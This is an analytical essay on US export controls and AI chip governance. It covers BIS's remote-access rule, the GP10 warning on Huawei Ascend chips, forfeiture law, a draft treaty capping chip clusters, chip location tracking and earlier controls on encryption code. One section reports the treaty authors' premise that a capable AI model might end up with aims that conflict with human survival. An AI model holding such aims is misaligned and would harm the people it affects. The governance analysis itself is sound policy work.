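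Technology could supply part of the missing information. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require chips to carry security mechanisms, mainly to verify their location. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the industry's trade body, said in its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) that it opposed smuggling but could not support "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". But sellers who can't track their chips are poorly placed to notice diversion after delivery. Even a perfect location check would only help with smuggling. It would show that the Norwegian chips were still in Norway, but not that a Chinese carmaker was renting them.

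WilmerHale calls the 12 million threshold "notably low" and compares it with the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced and has now rescinded. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains that the rule would have let a buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. That is equivalent to about 1,700 H100s. The comparison is imperfect because the older figure limited annual shipments to each buyer, while the new one limits the computing power that restricted companies can use at any one time.

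The threshold is better judged by what 750 H100s can do. At 40 percent of their peak speed, they would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, its leading model in 2023, so a company at the limit would need more than two years to match that run. The threshold is therefore low if the aim is only to stop Chinese companies from training the largest models in rented data centres. But BIS also wants to stop them from running advanced models for military and intelligence work, and 750 H100s are more than enough to run many models that others have trained.

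The most serious objection is that BIS may lack the power to make parts of the rule. The 2018 export statute covers changes in an item's end use or end user within a foreign country, which gives BIS a respectable argument that new restricted use of a chip needs a licence. But the argument works only if a customer who rents time on a chip remotely counts as using it. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was a service outside its rules, and it supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it express authority. *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in January 2026, but it had not become law when BIS issued the rule. BIS's support for the bill doesn't prove that it lacked the power already, since agencies often ask Congress to remove doubt. A company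 challenging the rule in court would also have to overcome the statute's exemption from ordinary judicial review, which FedEx failed to do.

BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", because companies headquartered in China already needed a licence to receive the chips, even outside China. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), BIS treats remote access as a form of diversion that raises the same concerns as shipping the chips to China. On policy, BIS has the stronger argument, because a Chinese laboratory can train much the same model on 5,000 rented chips in Malaysia as on 5,000 smuggled ones in Shenzhen, though the US can still cut off access to the rented chips.

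BIS is less convincing about the past. It says the 2023 control on chips "for an entity" headquartered in a restricted country always covered some rented chips, such as those in a data centre where a Chinese company remotely used more than half of the computing power. It advises companies that broke the rule under this interpretation to report themselves. National Law Review objects that the 2023 rule didn't expressly say this, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable. Prosecutors would struggle to prove that a company acted wilfully if it had relied on BIS's earlier advice about computing services. To impose a civil fine, BIS would have to show at most that the company knew whom the chips were for. The company's mistake about the law would affect only the size of the fine.

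## Huawei's Ascend chips: hardware presumed unlawful for every user

Huawei's Ascend processors are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's AI chips. Huawei doesn't buy them from an American exporter, so BIS can't require a licence for their sale to Huawei. In May 2025, BIS instead warned that anyone who uses an Ascend chip, in any country and for any purpose, risks breaking American export law.

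The warning relies on General Prohibition Ten (GP10) of the EAR. BIS's *General prohibitions and determination of applicability* bars anyone from buying, selling, financing, storing, using, lending, moving, disposing of or otherwise servicing an item subject to the EAR with knowledge that a violation "has occurred, is about to occur, or is intended to occur" in connection with it. No licence exceptions apply.

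GP10 resembles the crime of receiving stolen goods. A stolen bicycle looks like any other, and the buyer commits a crime only if he knows it was stolen. Under GP10, two identical chips can likewise differ in legal status because the manufacturer had a licence for only one of them, whereas a purely item-bound control would treat them alike. GP10 also applies regardless of the user's purpose, so a hospital that knowingly uses an unlawfully made chip to read X-rays violates it just as a weapons laboratory would.

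For most of its history, GP10 mattered mainly to companies that had disclosed their own violations. Peter Lichtenbaum, a lawyer who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department, explains in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (2025) that a company which discovered it had exported an item illegally had to stop dealing with that item until BIS gave permission. BIS has also fined companies under a parallel provision. GW Thompson Law describes a case against Unisol, which ignored a warning about the control status of some thermal cameras and sold them for export to Latin America without licences.

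### Why the chips are probably tainted

BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) lists the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as examples. Its warning extends to any chip powerful enough to fall under 3A090 if the company that developed or produced it is located or headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, or has its ultimate parent there.

BIS bases its authority over Chinese chips on its *foreign direct product* rules, which extend the EAR to some foreign-made goods if their makers used certain American software or technology, or machines that are products of American technology. BIS thinks any Chinese chip this advanced probably depended on at least one of these.

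If so, the designer probably needed a licence to send the design files to the factory, and the factory probably needed one to send the finished chips back. The involvement of certain companies on the Entity List, which has included Huawei since 2019, could also trigger a licence requirement. BIS concludes that the design or production of the chips probably involved at least one violation unless someone obtained the necessary licences.

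Other evidence supports the presumption for Huawei, including the TSMC silicon found in one of its processors. Huawei's main manufacturer in China is thought to be SMIC, which has bought American machines and was the customer in the Applied Materials case.

The argument is weaker for a less well-known Chinese chip because it combines several probabilities. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the EAR covers the chip, a 90 percent chance that its maker then needed a licence, and a 90 percent chance that the maker didn't get one. The chance of a violation is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent, and the EAR doesn't specify whether that is a "high" probability. BIS could remove one of these doubts for the 910C, since it issues the licences and must know whether it ever granted one for that chip, but it doesn't state in the guidance that it never did.

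### How a warning creates knowledge

Under the EAR, being aware that a violation is highly probable counts as knowing about it, so BIS can give people that knowledge by telling them a violation is likely. Lichtenbaum thinks the notice has "effectively ensured that the knowledge element in GP10 is satisfied" for the whole industry, and he compares it to a notice letter addressed to everyone.

BIS had used the technique once before. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, it began publishing a list of aircraft that had apparently flown into Russia in breach of new controls, and warned that anyone who serviced them risked prosecution. The list grew to hundreds of aircraft. BIS listed each aircraft because of flights it had made, but it has presumed whole models of chip unlawful because of how companies generally make such chips. Mechanics could check the list before servicing an aircraft,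 but a data-centre manager has no comparable record of a particular 910C's history.

In practice the manager only needs to read the model number. Hughes Hubbard concludes that data centres wanting to comply would have to stop using these chips until the supplier confirmed that it had BIS's authorisation or BIS granted it. GP10 therefore works almost like an item-bound control for a company that has read the notice, even though BIS did not add the chips' users to any licensing rule.

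But the notice doesn't give knowledge to a buyer who has never heard of it. A clinic in Jakarta that buys a scanner with an Ascend chip inside may not know what the chip is or how BIS views it. It is also unclear whether a buyer has knowledge if they have read the notice but honestly believe that their particular chip is lawful. The Model Penal Code, an influential model for American criminal statutes, treats awareness that a fact is highly probable as knowledge of it, unless the person actually believes it isn't true. The EAR's definition has no such exception, so BIS could argue that the buyer's belief doesn't matter. For a criminal conviction, prosecutors would still have to prove wilfulness, and a sincere belief that the chip was lawful would be a strong defence.

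### Asking Huawei for the paperwork

BIS tells anyone who plans to deal with such a chip to confirm with the supplier first that BIS authorised both the transfer of production technology from the designer to the factory and the transfer of the chip from the factory to the designer or other supplier. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) notes that a buyer can overcome the presumption of a violation, but that this will be difficult in practice. Huawei has little reason to discuss its manufacturing with customers to help an agency that has spent years trying to restrict it, and if it never had the licences, an honest answer would confirm the violation.

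BIS also promises not to take enforcement action against someone who obtains a chip "solely for the purpose of technical analysis or evaluation", such as a laboratory that cuts open a 910C to find out what it can do. The promise covers tests of "an individual IC", meaning a single chip, so it probably doesn't protect a company that rents a thousand of them to see how quickly they train a model. This narrow exception based on purpose makes sense, because the American government and its allies need to know how good Huawei's chips are. But BIS has only promised not to enforce the prohibition in these cases, and the prohibition itself still applies.

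### Objections to the warning

Within two days, a spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of restricting Chinese chips "on trumped-up charges" and urged it to correct its "wrong practices", according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Urges BIS to Rescind Guidance Outlining Restrictions on Huawei Ascend Chips*. Later that month, the ministry warned that anyone who helped carry out the American measure might be breaking China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. A company with business in both countries could therefore face a penalty in the United States for using the chips and in China for refusing to use them.

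The complaint about unilateral action has some force. If a Malaysian company buys a Chinese chip for use in Malaysia, the company and the chip may never have been in the United States. Crowell & Moring point out that the only American connection is the one BIS asserts through the foreign direct product rules. BIS seems to have reconsidered its wording, as it first announced that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated export controls, then replaced this with a warning about the risks of using them. The new wording was more accurate, because GP10 requires both a violation, which BIS has only presumed, and knowledge of it.

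It is also unclear which activities connected with an Ascend chip GP10 covers. Lichtenbaum reports that BIS officials have told industry groups that most such activities raise a GP10 problem. The officials' examples included exporting a part that someone else will build into a server containing an Ascend chip. They also said that a software company services the chip if it provides updates that support the chip's use. Lichtenbaum finds the legal basis for this unclear. The software example is easier to defend, because GP10 covers anyone who "otherwise" services an item, and code that keeps a chip running arguably does so. But a company that supplies cooling fans for the server isn't using or servicing the chip, and no violation has occurred in connection with the fans.

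### A warning without a test case

As of early December 2026, BIS does not appear to have penalised anyone for using an Ascend chip. In October the Federal Communications Commission, which approves wireless devices for sale in the United States, barred a dashcam and a video transmitter that contained Huawei AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *FCC issues first bans under new chip-level rule*. But the FCC acted under its own rule, which is based on the chip inside the device and does not require proof of what the device's maker knew about the chip's history.

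Malaysia may provide the first test. The Business Times' *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning*, a Bloomberg report from September 2026, said the government was leaning towards the 910C for a national AI project worth about $494 million. Stan (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*, noted that no government had yet challenged BIS's authority by publicly refusing to comply. In November the United States offered $50 million towards the project, and American companies might also take part, according to The Business Times' *US, Malaysia to strengthen sovereign AI cloud development*. Malaysia kept control over what to buy. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* reports that the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, told parliament on 1 December that he would accept American conditions on chips that American companies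 make in Malaysia, but not restrictions on investment by Chinese companies.

The US government has therefore tried to outbid Huawei as well as warn its customers. Outbidding may be the better strategy, since penalizing Malaysia would invite a dispute over jurisdiction that BIS might not win. Even without penalties, the warning can influence private companies. A cloud company that also needs Nvidia chips can't easily risk losing access to them, and Crowell & Moring note that BIS can put a foreign company on the Entity List for acting against American interests even if it has broken no American law.

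### Proceedings against the thing

Under GP10, the government penalises a person for dealing with a tainted item. In *civil forfeiture*, it sues the property itself, which explains case names such as *United States v. 1960 Bags of Coffee* (1814). Someone had imported the coffee in breach of a trade embargo, and the Supreme Court let the government take it even from someone who had bought it in good faith.

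In *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996), the Supreme Court held by five to four that an owner's innocence was still no constitutional defence to forfeiture. Police had caught John Bennis with a prostitute in a Pontiac he owned jointly with his wife, Tina, and a Michigan court ordered the car forfeited as a public nuisance. Tina Bennis had not known what her husband was doing and wanted compensation for her share. Chief Justice Rehnquist, ruling against her, relied on a long line of cases in which owners had lost property because of how someone else used it. Justice Stevens, dissenting, accepted that the government could seize a freighter full of smuggled goods, but not an ocean liner just because one passenger had sinned on board.

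Under Stevens's distinction, an unlawfully made processor is more like the smuggled cargo than like the Pontiac, because the violation brought it into existence. Even a judge who sympathised with Tina Bennis might allow the government to seize it, though taking it from a blameless buyer would still be harsh.

Congress softened the federal rule in the Civil Asset Forfeiture Reform Act of 2000. Someone who owned the property at the time of the crime can now keep it by proving that they didn't know about the illegal conduct, or that they did all they reasonably could to stop it once they learned of it. Someone who acquired the property later must prove that they paid for it and neither knew nor had reasonable cause to believe that it was subject to forfeiture. The defence doesn't cover contraband or anything else that is illegal to possess.

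The defence has other gaps. Congress excluded customs forfeitures from it, as well as forfeitures under a 1917 statute on illegal exports, which BIS's *Enforcement and Protective Measures* cites as one of the laws allowing forfeiture. The government can also use criminal forfeiture, which under the U.S. Code covers items exported in violation of the controls, but only as part of a convicted person's sentence.

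### What an innocent owner can do

A Malaysian company that bought a server with Ascend chips in 2024, before BIS issued its warning, would have a good innocent-owner defence in an ordinary federal forfeiture case, though American agents couldn't seize a server in Kuala Lumpur without local help. A company that bought the same server in 2026 after reading the warning would have a much weaker defence, because it would have had reason to suspect the chips.

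The 2024 buyer could still violate GP10, which depends on what it knows when it uses the server rather than when it paid. Once it learns of the probable violation, it may not use or sell the chips or, on a literal reading, store or dispose of them. The innocent-owner defence would protect its title to the server but would not permit it to use the server.

Anyone may notify BIS's enforcement office of a violation and request permission to keep dealing with the item. If BIS agrees, those later dealings are lawful. But the requester must explain when and how the violation occurred, which a Huawei customer is unlikely to know. Owners can return an illegally exported item to the United States just by giving notice, but that doesn't help much with a chip that came from China.

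BIS has been more lenient in other cases. After the comprehensive embargo on Libya ended in 2004, it let people uninvolved in the original violations use and service many illegally exported items there, provided they reported the details within 90 days. More sensitive items needed a licence, which BIS was inclined to grant for civilian uses. In May 2026, BIS restated the licence requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries but, according to Financial Express' *US closes loophole that may have let advanced Nvidia, AMD AI chips*, did not require data centres that already had the American chips to stop using them.

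A similar arrangement would be fair to people who bought Ascend chips before May 2025. They could keep using the chips if they reported how many they had and didn't resell them. Penalising these buyers can't deter purchases they have already made, and BIS would learn from their reports where the chips were. The main drawback is that Huawei would keep some foreign customers, along with the maintenance work and the chance to sell them upgrades. BIS may find that unacceptable, since Lichtenbaum describes the aim as deterring companies from using Chinese chips in place of American ones.

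### Seizing a file

When the government seizes a chip, the holder loses its computing power. Seizing a drive that holds a copy of some model weights achieves far less, because every other copy still works. A forfeiture order against the drive doesn't cover a second copy on a server abroad, so the government would have to find that copy and bring another case. Criminal forfeiture can cover unlawfully exported technology as well as goods, but only if it is the convicted person's property. If that person had already sent the weights to ten other people, the forfeiture wouldn't cover their copies.

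The government can issue a public warning like the one about Ascend chips without finding each copy. BIS could in principle announce that a particular set of weights had probably left the country unlawfully, and a cloud company might then refuse to run them. But the company would have to recognise the file, which is harder than recognising a 910C by its model number, because anyone can rename a file and changing a single weight gives it a different digital fingerprint.

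## Proposals to license or cap the ownership of AI chips

Most of the American rules described so far apply when someone exports a chip, moves it or changes its use. An American company that buys 5,000 H100s for its own data centre needs no permission from BIS to keep them. Some researchers want governments to control who holds chips as well as the trade in them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a treaty might do so.

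Staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, wrote the draft. They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until someone can do it safely, which they think might take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition to enforce the ban. No government has adopted the draft, and they accept that the political will for it does not yet exist.

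### The sixteen-chip line

The draft bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations and requires prior approval for runs above 10²². Inspectors can't enforce those limits if they don't know where the chips are, so Article V controls the hardware too. It applies to any *covered chip cluster*, which is a set of chips with more computing power (a TPP above 253,184) or more memory (over 1,280 gigabytes) than 16 H100s. BIS's November 2026 threshold for remote access is about 47 times higher.

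Each country would have 120 days to find every such cluster on its territory, move it to a declared site, and send the coalition a register of the chips' locations, types, numbers and, where available, serial numbers. The country would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved a chip. A broken chip would count as a working one until the coalition had certified its destruction. Inspectors could install cameras and measure power use. If they couldn't determine what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

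A company could own any number of chips at a declared site, so the rule works like a licence above 16 H100s and caps only the chips held elsewhere. Article V makes no exception for a good purpose. A hospital with 24 H100s would have to declare them and accept monitoring even if it used them only to read X-rays. Military data centres that have nothing to do with AI would still be checked, but less intrusively.

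The draft considers purpose in two places. Under Article II, anyone who develops AI beyond the training limits without authorisation "shall be assumed" to be aiming at superintelligence, so nobody has to prove that aim. Article V forbids splitting a cluster "to evade" the rule, so a university that sent one of its three servers to another campus might have to explain why.

The draft is less clear about fault. Article V is addressed to governments and sets no penalty for owners, so each country would have to decide what an owner must have known to be at fault. American and English judges disagreed on that question in gun cases.

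### Why good intentions don't make a holder safe

The Chemical Weapons Convention can use a purpose test because chlorine held for water treatment does not become a weapon unless someone decides to use it as one. Scher and colleagues think AI training is different. Developers don't write a model's behaviour line by line, and nobody can reliably read a model's aims from its weights or predict what it will be able to do. If a sufficiently capable model turned out to have aims that conflicted with human survival, the danger would be the same even if its developers had hoped to cure cancer. They therefore want a treaty strong enough to stop superintelligence from "being made accidentally".

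This argument goes further than the usual complaint that people lie about their intentions. Even a perfect lie detector that exposed every terrorist who applied for chips would pass a sincere developer who was about to make a catastrophic mistake. Governments already regulate some industries on this basis. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant, even though nobody suspects the operators of wanting a meltdown.

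The argument depends on its premise about accidents. A 2023 survey cited in its support found that 38 percent of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms people at every task. Someone who thinks such accidents very unlikely will worry mainly about deliberate misuse, where the holder's intent matters a great deal.

Even if the premise is right, it concerns training rather than ownership. A hospital that runs an existing model on its X-rays isn't creating a new one. The case for controlling the hospital's chips also depends on the claim that outsiders can't tell what unmonitored chips are doing. That is largely true today, because the same chips can train models and run them. But according to the proposal, two to five more years of development might produce chips that inspectors could monitor remotely, and owners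 would then have less need to move their chips into declared sites.

A simpler technique is to connect the chips with slow cables. Training requires chips to exchange much more data than running a finished model does, so a data centre with slow connections can run a model for customers but can't efficiently train a large one. Inspectors would not have to trust the owner's intentions, because the slow connections would limit training whatever the owner intended.

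### Three servers in one building

A firm with two of the usual eight-chip H100 servers has 16 chips and 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so it falls just outside the rule. A third server would bring it within the rule. By the paper's estimate, 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so 24 would cost about $750,000. Owners at that level would typically be start-ups, university departments and companies that prefer to run models on their own premises. Very few individuals own that many chips.

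It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the limit. A single server with eight of Nvidia's B200s would exceed it. Gaming hardware might count too, because the draft's definition of an AI chip can include hardware that people can effectively repurpose for AI. About 48 RTX 4090 gaming cards have the computing power of 16 H100s. According to the paper, nobody would exceed the limit by accident with a few old games consoles. That is true, but a gaming café with fifty RTX 4090 PCs might. The draft leaves the exact definition of an AI chip to an annex, which would have to settle whether such hardware counts.

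The proposal sets such a low limit because of how long a banned training run would take on clusters of different sizes. The table gives the proposal's estimates, which assume that the chips run at half their peak speed on 8-bit numbers, and its target dates for registering each size of cluster.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations | Target date for registration |
|---|---|---|
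| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | Never |

If the limit were 1,000 chips, someone could complete a banned run in under two weeks without declaring anything. But this depends on how much computation a training run can use before it is banned. A government that thought the danger started at 10²⁶ operations could let people keep 1,000 undeclared H100s, since a banned run would take them more than three years. That limit would exempt nearly all hospitals and university departments. Much of the disagreement about ownership is therefore about how much training is dangerous, and the paper acknowledges that nobody knows.

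### Chips already in use

A few large data centres hold most of the world's AI chips, so starting with the largest clusters would quickly bring most chips under monitoring. The two-year target for the smallest clusters is hard to reconcile with the 120-day deadline in Article V, but it seems more realistic.

Large data centres could generally stay where they are and accept monitoring. Owners of fewer than 1,000 H100s would have to move them to a shared secure site, but would still own them and could use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Anyone with 16 H100s or fewer could keep them at home, provided they didn't combine them with other people's or rotate them between sites to avoid monitoring. Governments could offer to buy the chips or subsidise the electricity. Under the proposal, the US government might also take chips through eminent domain, which requires it to pay compensation.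 These terms are more lenient than American firearms law, which gives the holder of an unregistered grenade no way to register it late.

Smuggled chips would be much harder to register, because their owners have no reason to come forward and the sales records are false or missing. Scher and colleagues think that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have probably reached China illegally. One of them, Peter Barnett, argues in *The Closing Window* (2026) that governments can track new chips much more easily than chips already sold, since only a few factories make them. But a government that registered only new chips would still leave the smuggled ones available for a secret training run.

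### Malaysia's disclosure plan

A government can also make owners declare their chips without limiting how many they hold or where. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*, Malaysia does not require a licence to import AI chips and has not required data centres to identify their end users. American AI chips have needed a permit to leave the country since July 2025. In November 2026 reporters asked the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, about a local company accused of channelling Nvidia chips to Chinese users. He replied that he could not see what law he would use to investigate the company if it had bought the chips for its own data centres, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026).

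Johari's disclosure plan would require data centres to report their operators, locations, chip imports and power use. He later limited the plan to chips under US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Another ministry expects to present a data-centre bill to Parliament in 2027.

Disclosure would help only if the government could check it. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) cites Tom's Hardware's argument that nobody can work out how many chips a site has from its power use alone. The minister had not said whether operators would have to give serial numbers or admit inspectors. Without serial numbers, an operator could re-export 500 declared chips and show an inspector 500 others. Many operators also rent out only space and power, so they may know little about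 who uses the chips. Confidentiality agreements may stop them from disclosing what they do know.

### Chips that report where they are

*US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026) reports that the US Chip Security Act would require location checks and oblige chipmakers to tell the government if they suspect that prohibited users have their advanced AI chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version covers chips that companies export or move within a foreign country, but not chips that stay in the United States, and gives the Commerce Secretary up to a year to impose the requirement. An honest buyer's chips would need the same security mechanism as a smuggler's, but neither holder would need a licence to own them.

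Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (2026) lists three possible methods: inspections, statements by companies, and electronic "pings". In a ping system, a server at a known location could send the chip a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds would prove that the chip was less than 1,500 kilometres away. The industry's trade body has called such mechanisms potentially infeasible, but Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could build them, though they put nothing in writing.

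Inspections need no new technology, but the committee's text calls only for "periodic" ones. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, points out that owners who know when inspectors are coming can move the evidence beforehand.

The bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026. On 3 December, the last committee chairman whose approval it needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Congress had not yet voted on the final package. The White House had engaged with lawmakers on the bill in November without endorsing it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

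### The burden on ordinary users

A fair objection to an ownership cap is that it would mostly affect people who were never going to build a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues reply that owners could keep running existing models, and that using your own chips remotely is not very different from renting time in the cloud. The coalition could also make exceptions to the training limits for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

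This is a good answer for a company that runs a customer-service chatbot, but a weaker one for a university. On the paper's assumptions, a department with 24 H100s would reach 10²² operations in about five days. To train a model for longer, it would have to disclose all its code and data and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Those requirements would end many academic projects, and a hospital might be unable to share its patients' records even under the draft's rules on confidentiality. A higher ownership threshold would spare most of these users, but it would also allow more undeclared computing power.

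### Training spread over many sites

Someone could try to stay under the cap by splitting a training run among small clusters connected over the internet. Assembling 1,000 H100s this way would take 63 sites with no more than 16 chips each. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to splitting up bank deposits to avoid money-laundering checks, and reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents. It is unclear whether the method can keep up with the most advanced models. The paper also cites a sceptic, Mueller, who argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require total control of distributed computing everywhere.

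The draft already treats chips that are networked to work together as one cluster, wherever they are. The 63 sites, each lawful on its own, would therefore break the rule once they joined the run, but they would be hard to find. The memory limit helps, because in many distributed methods each site has to hold its own copy of the model. Barnett also suggests lowering the permitted cluster size or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, though he concedes that a competent adversary might hide the transfers.

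A cap can be useful without stopping all distributed computing, though Mueller is right that no government could see every small cluster. A company that secretly ran 63 sites would need many employees and suppliers, any of whom might talk. An intelligence agency could keep that many sites secret more easily.

### How quickly the threshold would date

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. According to Barnett, estimates of this improvement range from threefold to 60-fold a year. At the lowest rate, a 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year, and to fewer than two after two years, to give the same protection. At the highest rate, a single H100 could do more within a year than 16 can now.

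Scher and colleagues would let the coalition lower the thresholds, but they accept that the thresholds can't fall far enough to cover home computers, so they want to prohibit research that makes training much more efficient. This ban would intrude far more than registering servers, since it would control what scientists may study and publish. Without the ban, a cap on chips would probably delay dangerous training by a few years at most.

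The cap would also be much less effective against a dangerous model that already existed. Barnett notes that a model that takes 10,000 or more chips to train may run on only a few. The draft lets people keep using older models on the grounds that those available in August 2025 could not do much to help create a superintelligence. If later models can, governments would have to monitor clusters well below the 16-chip threshold.

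### Giving governments the switch

A government that kept a register of every large cluster and could switch off the chips could use these powers against a newspaper or an opposition party as well as a reckless laboratory. Scher and colleagues admit that parts of their plan could serve authoritarian ends. They reply that the present course is worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. They also propose narrow legal powers, transparency, and shared control between countries.

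Their comparison persuades only those who expect superintelligence fairly soon. For everyone else, abuse of a register is the more immediate danger. Shared control is the more useful safeguard, since American and Chinese inspectors would each have a reason to expose the other side's secret clusters. It would help a dissident less if neither government wanted to protect the dissident's chips. A purely national register would lack even that safeguard, and Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips. The law would then limit private owners while the state kept an undeclared supply.

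## Encryption code and gun files: controls on things that can be copied

Inspectors can count chips, move them to a declared site and switch them off, but they can't reliably do any of this with a file that people can copy. The United States has nevertheless tried to control encryption programs and designs for 3D-printed guns much as it controls physical goods.

### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996 the State Department generally treated encryption software as a munition, so exporting it required the same kind of licence as exporting weapons. Officials feared that foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers would use it to hide their communications from American intelligence.

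Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, devised an encryption method he called Snuffle. As Judge Betty Fletcher recounted in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), he described it in an academic paper, in English instructions, and in *source code*, the text of a program as a programmer writes it. The source code took fewer than four printed pages. The State Department told him he needed a licence to export any of the three, though it exempted the paper after he sued.

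Bernstein wrote Snuffle partly as a protest. The regulations covered encryption programs but not one-way hash functions, which turn data into a short code that nobody can turn back into the original data. He thought the distinction absurd because a programmer could easily build an encryption system around a hash function, and he used Snuffle to show how. His code left out the hash function, so it couldn't encrypt anything until somebody added one, but the department still classed it as a munition.

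In 1994 the State Department told Philip Karn, an engineer, that he could freely export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook with source code printed in it, but that he needed a licence to export a floppy disk containing the same code. Karn sued and lost in 1996. Judge Charles Richey assumed that the code was speech, but he thought the government was regulating the disk for what it could do in a computer rather than for the ideas in it. The distinction made some practical sense, since typing or scanning printed code takes time and introduces errors. But in 1997 volunteers in Europe rebuilt PGP, a popular encryption program, by scanning its source code from books that had left the United States lawfully.

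### Source code as speech

Bernstein did better in court. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1996), Judge Marilyn Patel held that the licence requirement was an unlawful *prior restraint*, a rule that stops people from publishing without first getting permission. At the end of that year, President Clinton moved control of non-military encryption to the Commerce Department, which kept a licence requirement under the EAR. Bernstein challenged the new rules and won again, and a federal appeals court upheld the ruling two to one in 1999.

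Fletcher, writing for the majority, reasoned that programmers write source code for people to read. A computer can't run it until another program translates it into *object code*, the instructions that the machine follows. Cryptographers use source code as mathematicians use equations, to state an idea precisely so that colleagues can test it. The government replied that it was regulating only the code's function. In a recommendation that Fletcher quoted, the National Security Agency called for a purely item-bound control, under which officials would regulate encryption software "solely on the basis of what it does", whatever ideas it contained and whatever the exporter intended. Fletcher answered that expression doesn't lose constitutional protection just because it also does something useful.

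Judge Nelson, dissenting, thought that people rarely export encryption code to communicate ideas. Most recipients can't read it and just want to keep their messages secret. He would have let Bernstein argue that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to his own academic work, but not that they were invalid for everyone.

Fletcher's decision also relied heavily on the licensing procedure. Officials had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, who had no deadline, and rejected applicants could not go to court. She stressed that much software surely isn't expressive, and she left open whether object code could be. Her opinion is not binding, because the court withdrew it later in 1999 to rehear the case and the rehearing never took place.

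A decision in favour of Peter Junger, an Ohio law professor who wanted to post encryption code on his website, has lasted longer. In 2000 another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, just as musicians use scores that most people can't read. But it told judges to account for the code's function by applying *intermediate scrutiny*. Under that test, a law can restrict speech if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and does not burden much more speech than necessary. The court did not decide whether the export rules passed.

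### The government gives way

By then the controls were also failing commercially. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, and American software companies complained that they were losing sales. In January 2000 the Commerce Department let people post encryption source code online without a licence if they emailed the government a copy or the web address.

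BIS now treats published encryption source code as outside the EAR, and since 2021 it has required the notification email only for code that uses proprietary or unpublished cryptographic methods. Unpublished encryption software is still on the control list, although exporters can often use a licence exception. A program on a company's private server can therefore be controlled until the company publishes it. A licence requirement achieves little once foreign armies can download the program, even though exempting published code seems at odds with the aim of keeping it from them. BIS has taken the same approach to published weights.

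### The Liberator

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company, posted files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. People downloaded them about 100,000 times in roughly two days. The State Department then told the company by letter to take the files down and treat them as controlled until officials decided whether they were. The company complied, but other people had already put copies on file-sharing sites.

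Defense Distributed sued in 2015. The following year an appeals court in New Orleans refused to suspend the restriction while the case continued. The majority reasoned that any new files the company posted would stay online forever even if it later lost, so a temporary suspension would have a permanent effect. It didn't decide whether the files were speech. Judge Edith Jones dissented because she thought the department was imposing an unlawful prior restraint.

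The department settled in 2018, agreeing to allow publication and pay nearly $40,000 of the company's legal costs. A group of states sued to stop the change. A federal judge in Seattle blocked it within days, and in 2019 set it aside because the department had not properly explained why it changed its position or given Congress the required notice.

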